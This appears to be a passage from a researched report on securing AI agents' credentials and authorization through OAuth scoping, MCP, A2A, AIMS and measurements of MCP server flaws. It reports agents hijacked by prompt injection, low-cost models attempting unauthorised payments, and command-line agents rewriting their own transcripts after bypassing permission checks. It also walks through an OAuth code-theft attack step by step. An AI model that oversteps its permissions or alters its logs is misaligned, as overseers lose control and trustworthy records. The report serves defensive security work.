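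Narrow rules can reduce the number of approval requests. In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6% of rule changes needed approval. Dana's company could allow payments that match a purchase order and a registered account, and ask her only about exceptions. The notification should explain what is unusual, because Dana can't tell whether a long account number is correct, but she can act on "this is not the account we paid last month".

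### Is scoping the foundation or a distraction?

Identity and scope are worth putting in place first because they don't depend on the model. As Rashidi puts it, a hijacked model gains nothing if the system around it refuses the action. A cleverer prompt injection can't make the bank accept a token meant for the document store. The other defences also depend on identity and scope, because a broker has to know which agent is calling, and an agent that still has the shared API key can bypass the program that checks its calls.

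Critics reply that the attacker often wants the agent to do something it is allowed to do. Sharma and colleagues call OAuth's scopes "the wrong abstraction" because they permit a type of action, such as a transfer, without specifying the amount or recipient. Rich authorization requests can specify both, but Sharma and colleagues object that someone must know the values in advance and approve each call.

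That objection is strong for a task like paying a quarter of a changing balance, but weak for Dana's invoice, because the company knows the amount and the payee before any agent starts work. Scoping prevents more harm when the company can specify more of the task in advance, and for routine payments it can prevent nearly all of the harm described here.

It does much less for an assistant that reads Dana's inbox and answers her mail, because neither the recipients nor the contents are known beforehand. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if an agent may send email, an injection can leak sensitive data in a message that looks ordinary. Data-flow rules and approvals can catch some of these messages. Giving the assistant no access to the supplier contracts is a more reliable way to keep it from leaking them.

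## What do agent protocols and frameworks require, and what is deployed?

Developers who connect an agent to a document store or a bank rarely design its credentials from scratch. Most use a protocol that sets the format of the calls and a framework that runs the agent's loop, and they often keep the default security settings of both. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) connects agents to one another. Both can carry short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens, but neither requires them. Many live systems still rely on static keys or accept calls with no credential.

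### MCP's rules for remote servers

MCP is widely used. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads of MCP's SDKs recently passed 400 million, though automated builds probably account for many of those.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, authorization is optional. A remote server that uses it acts as an OAuth resource server, like the bank in Dana's payment. If Dana's company offered its document store through such a server, the reader would get access like this:

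1. The reader's program sends a request without a token. The server refuses and points to a file that names its authorization server. It should also list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The program reads the file and contacts the authorization server. If it has no client identifier there, it obtains one.
3. Dana approves the access through the authorization code flow, with PKCE. The program names the MCP server in a `resource` parameter, both when it asks for approval and when it redeems the code.
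4. The program sends the access token with every request, and the server checks that the token was meant for it.

MCP clients must send the `resource` parameter, the resource indicator that limits a token's audience, even to authorization servers that don't support it. Such a server may issue a token that names no audience. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) then requires the MCP server to reject the token or find another way to confirm that the token was meant for it. The MCP server also must not forward a client's token to the services behind it, a practice Kasselman and colleagues call an anti-pattern.

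MCP recommends short-lived access tokens but doesn't require them. Its core rules use bearer tokens and don't restrict each token to a single task.

A token's scope can grow during a session. If the reader has "documents:read" and attempts something that needs "documents:write", the server can refuse and name the missing scope. The reader's program should then request a new token that covers both. Requesting both saves Dana from approving the same scopes repeatedly, but it is the opposite of attenuation. The starting scope can also be too broad. If the server's first refusal doesn't list any scopes, the program requests every scope that the server advertises. In MCP, that list is supposed to be minimal, but a careless developer could advertise every scope.

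The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) includes a defence against mix-up attacks, in which an attacker who controls one of an agent's authorization servers tries to make the agent send it a code that an honest server issued. The agent's program must now record which server it contacted and compare that with the issuer named in the reply. The protocol only advises authorization servers to name themselves, so the check does nothing if a server neither includes its name nor advertises that it will.

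An agent's program starts a local MCP server on the same machine and exchanges messages with it directly. Under MCP's guidance, these servers should skip the OAuth process and take credentials from their environment. Developers could supply a short-lived token this way, but the secrets GitGuardian found in MCP configuration files suggest that many paste in a key instead.

### How an A2A agent declares what it accepts

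An agent that uses A2A publishes a card, a file that describes its skills and how to call it. The A2A specification lets the card declare five kinds of credential: API keys, HTTP authentication such as passwords or bearer tokens, OAuth, OpenID Connect and mTLS. Part of the payments agent's card might look like this:

```
"securitySchemes": {
  "company-certificate": {
    "mtlsSecurityScheme": {}
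  },
  "company-oauth": {
    "oauth2SecurityScheme": {
      "flows": {
        "authorizationCode": {
          "authorizationUrl": "https://auth.company.example/authorize",
          "tokenUrl": "https://auth.company.example/token",
          "scopes": { "payments:create": "Create payments" },
          "pkceRequired": true
        }
      }
    }
  }
}
```

The coordinator reads the card, obtains a credential outside A2A and sends it with every request. The card format has no entry for token exchange, so the coordinator would have to learn about that option from the authorization server or its own settings.

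The payments agent must authenticate every request according to the requirements it has declared. But the security fields in its card are optional, so it may declare no requirements. It can also use the card to require callers to put an API key in the URL, where the key may end up in logs. MCP forbids putting access tokens in URLs. Signing the card is also optional, although a signature would help the coordinator detect a card altered to redirect its calls.

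Under A2A, the developer of the payments agent decides what an authenticated caller may do. The protocol sets no general rules for a token's audience or lifetime.

Version 1.0, released in March 2026, lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. If invoice 1182 exceeded the payments agent's limit, the agent could set its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. The coordinator could then pause its own task the same way and pass the request up the chain to Dana. The payments agent should receive any resulting credential through a separate secure channel, because sending it back down the chain would expose it to every agent on the way.

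A2A doesn't define what Dana's approval covers, how long it lasts or how she can withdraw it, as AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, has an interest in pointing out such gaps, but a working draft of A2A confirms this one. Under that draft, an agent must not assume that one approval covers later messages in the same task unless the agent's builder, the credential's issuer or an extension has specified that it does.

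An A2A request also has no standard field for the requested operation. The payments agent has to work it out from the message, which is often ordinary prose. A gateway between the two agents therefore can't apply a rule such as "the coordinator may request payments but not refunds" just by reading a field. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the caller declares the operation. The declaration could only narrow the caller's existing permissions, since a hijacked agent might otherwise declare authority it didn't have. No such extension is registered yet. Dana's company can avoid the problem for payments by putting the invoice, amount and payee in the token.

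### The IETF's AIMS model

Kasselman and colleagues set a stricter standard for credentials. Their draft describes an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), which combines existing standards and defines no new protocol. Its main part is a stack of layers, in which the upper layers depend on the lower ones. From the bottom up, they would look like this at Dana's company:

| Layer | Example for the reader agent |
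|---|---|
| Identifier | `spiffe://company.example/reader` |
| Credentials | The reader's SVID |
| Attestation | SPIRE's checks on the machine and the program |
| Provisioning | Delivery and renewal of SVIDs through the Workload API |
| Authentication | mTLS with the document store |
| Authorization | An OAuth access token for one invoice |
| Monitoring and remediation | Logs, and a signal that cuts off a hijacked reader |

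Two other components, policy and compliance, apply to the whole stack. Policy sets the rules, such as how long a credential may last, and compliance means checking whether agents and their operators follow them.

An A2A card that asks for an API key complies with A2A but goes against AIMS, which treats static keys as an "antipattern".

SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates* overstates the draft's authority by describing the first version, from March 2026, as mandating cryptographically bound credentials. That version was an individual submission, which anyone can make, and even the July revision describes itself as a proposal for best practices. The IETF's WIMSE group has since adopted the work as `draft-ietf-wimse-aims`, which means that it has agreed to work on the text but can still change any part of it, including the disputed classification of agents as workloads.

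### NIST, the OpenID Foundation and OWASP

NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues to gather comments for a possible project on applying identity standards to agents. The paper contains questions but no requirements. In its August post, NIST takes a firmer position against shared passwords and broad API keys.

In an October 2025 white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South argues that existing standards work reasonably well when agents stay within one organisation, but that problems remain unsolved when agents pass authority to other agents, work across organisations or need approval long after the user has left.

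The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, released a list of the top ten security risks for agentic applications in December 2025. Identity and privilege abuse ranks third, and insecure communication between agents ranks seventh. Goal hijacking and tool misuse rank first and second, and an attacker can often achieve them with an agent's legitimate credentials.

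### What 7,973 live MCP servers required

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, measured how far deployed servers fall short of the rules. They looked for signs of MCP in FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. A script then tried to open an MCP session with each one and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. Two researchers checked a random sample of 100 of these by hand and found that all but one were MCP servers.

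| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

The first row is less alarming than it looks, because most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one belonged to a company that had meant to keep it internal, and it let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. Any agent that can connect to an open server can use it, however narrow the agent's own tokens are.

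The search engines miss most servers on private networks and behind firewalls, so the shares describe only servers exposed to the internet. Internal servers could be better protected, or less protected if staff rely on the firewall.

### Flaws in the login process

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. They concentrated on the 1,118 servers that advertised dynamic client registration, which lets a program obtain a client identifier automatically. After they removed duplicates, broken servers and servers that outsiders couldn't log in to, 119 remained.

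The researchers connected to each server with a coding assistant, recorded the login traffic and looked for nine types of flaw. They could find some by reading the traffic, but for most they had to send altered requests, such as one with a different return address. They confirmed every finding by hand.

| Flaw | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone can register a client with any return address | 114 |
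| The server accepts logins without PKCE or with a weak form of it | 81 |
| The approval page doesn't show where the authorization code will go | 72 |
| The server accepts a return address that the client didn't register | 28 |
| The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| The server uses PKCE with the agent but not with the service behind it | 12 |
| An attacker can alter a return address stored inside the login request | 7 |
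| The same authorization code works more than once | 6 |
| The value that links the reply to the request is missing or predictable | 3 |

These counts add up to 335, ten more than the total in the paper.

An attacker could exploit the most common flaw against Dana as follows:

1. The attacker registers a client and gives a return address on their own website.
2. They send Dana a link to the authorization server's genuine login page, with that client's identifier in it.
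3. Dana logs in and approves the request.
4. The authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for an access token to Dana's account.

PKCE doesn't stop this attack, because the attacker started the login and knows the random string. Key binding doesn't help either, because the authorization server would bind the token to the attacker's key. Dana's best chance of noticing the attack is on the approval page, but on 72 of the servers that page didn't show where the code would go.

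All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but they may not represent MCP servers in general. The researchers selected servers that allow automatic registration, and the most common flaw is in that feature. The study doesn't show how the other 1,310 OAuth servers would have performed. The problem is also older than agents. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

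The July 2026 revision of MCP, published after the study, deprecates dynamic registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents. With these, a client's identifier is a web address, and the authorization server downloads a file from it that lists the client's permitted return addresses. An attacker can publish such a file too, but only on a website they control. The authorization server must show the user the host name of the return address, and it may accept only clients from domains it trusts. Servers can keep dynamic registration for compatibility, and MCP's policy is to wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature, so open registration could remain common well into 2027.

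### What frameworks check by default

A framework runs the tools that a model requests. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe. All of them limit which tools a model can request, but none checks by default whether the values in a request are allowed. For instance, a framework may confirm that an account number is text, but not that the account belongs to the supplier.

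To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output calling for a merchant's payout account to be changed to an attacker's, and LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. Dantuluri and Sundi say this audit reached a conclusion similar to their own.

The audit covers default settings in particular versions. Developers can add an approval step, and Stripe's own servers may make checks that don't appear in the public code. Developers can also restrict a Stripe API key to certain kinds of action, but within those limits the toolkit passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. A missing check in a framework matters less when the credential is narrow, as with Dana's bank token, which specifies the payee.

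Mellafe Zuvic also built a program, ScopeGate, that checks each tool call before it runs. It refuses any call to a tool that isn't on its list, any restricted value that the company hasn't approved and any payment above a ceiling. It blocked all 48 prepared attacks and all 29 unauthorised calls from a model that could see why earlier calls were refused and adjust its approach. The prepared attacks had exposed a mistake in an earlier version, which accepted a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number" because comparing that value with the ceiling didn't trigger a refusal.

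ScopeGate's rules are fixed in advance and don't depend on the task, so if all of the company's suppliers were on the approved list, a hijacked agent could still pay the wrong one.

Checks of this kind matter more for companies that run cheaper models. In a related test, also reported by Mellafe Zuvic, 12 low-cost models attempted the unauthorised action in 60% of trials on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. Rates varied widely within each group.

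### Why adoption lags

According to Zhou and colleagues, MCP required no authentication when it was released in November 2024, adopted OAuth in March 2025 and made audience checks mandatory in June 2025. They suggest that many developers built only what their servers needed to connect, and left out security checks that don't affect whether a connection works. A server without PKCE, for example, works normally unless someone attacks it.

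OAuth also takes more effort to set up than an API key, especially between organisations. According to AGNTCY, before an agent can call a partner's agent, someone has to register a client at the partner's authorization server, exchange a secret and maintain it, for every pairing of agent and partner. If Dana's company had three agents that each called 40 suppliers, it would need 120 registrations. Automatic registration avoids that work, which helps explain why 46% of the OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues found advertised it despite the risks. Client ID Metadata Documents also avoid most of that work, without letting clients register anonymously.

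Set-up is also getting easier inside organisations. The Model Context Protocol project now has a stable extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets an administrator give staff access to MCP servers through the company's login system, so staff don't have to connect each application separately.

Some obstacles are outside the agent developer's control. If a supplier's service accepts only API keys, Dana's company can't make it accept OAuth tokens. The company can ask for a key with narrow permissions and keep it in a broker, but the key will still be static. The supplier may be slow to switch to OAuth because it would have to pay for the change, while much of the benefit would go to its customers.

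Agents on personal computers are even harder to control, because they often run outside any identity system. If Dana starts a coding agent on her laptop, the operating system runs it under her account. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) examines command-line agents and finds that they have no identity of their own. An agent's action has the user's full authority whether the instruction came from the user, a file or a tool's output. SPIFFE could give Dana's agent a name, but only if someone installed the node daemon on her laptop and registered the agent. Even then, a hijacked agent could read any password or key that Dana's account can open and use it without requesting a token.

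The agents' own logs may not show what happened. According to *Ring-0 by Default*, the agents write their transcripts to files that their tools can modify. Two of the three agents tested rewrote their transcripts when running in a mode that bypasses permission checks. All three loaded a forged record as a user message when they resumed a session, so an attacker who altered the file could plant instructions for a later session.

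Dana could run the agent under a separate account or in a virtual machine that holds only one project's files and credentials. That would limit what a hijacked agent could reach, but the agent would also lose the easy access to her files and accounts that makes a personal agent useful.
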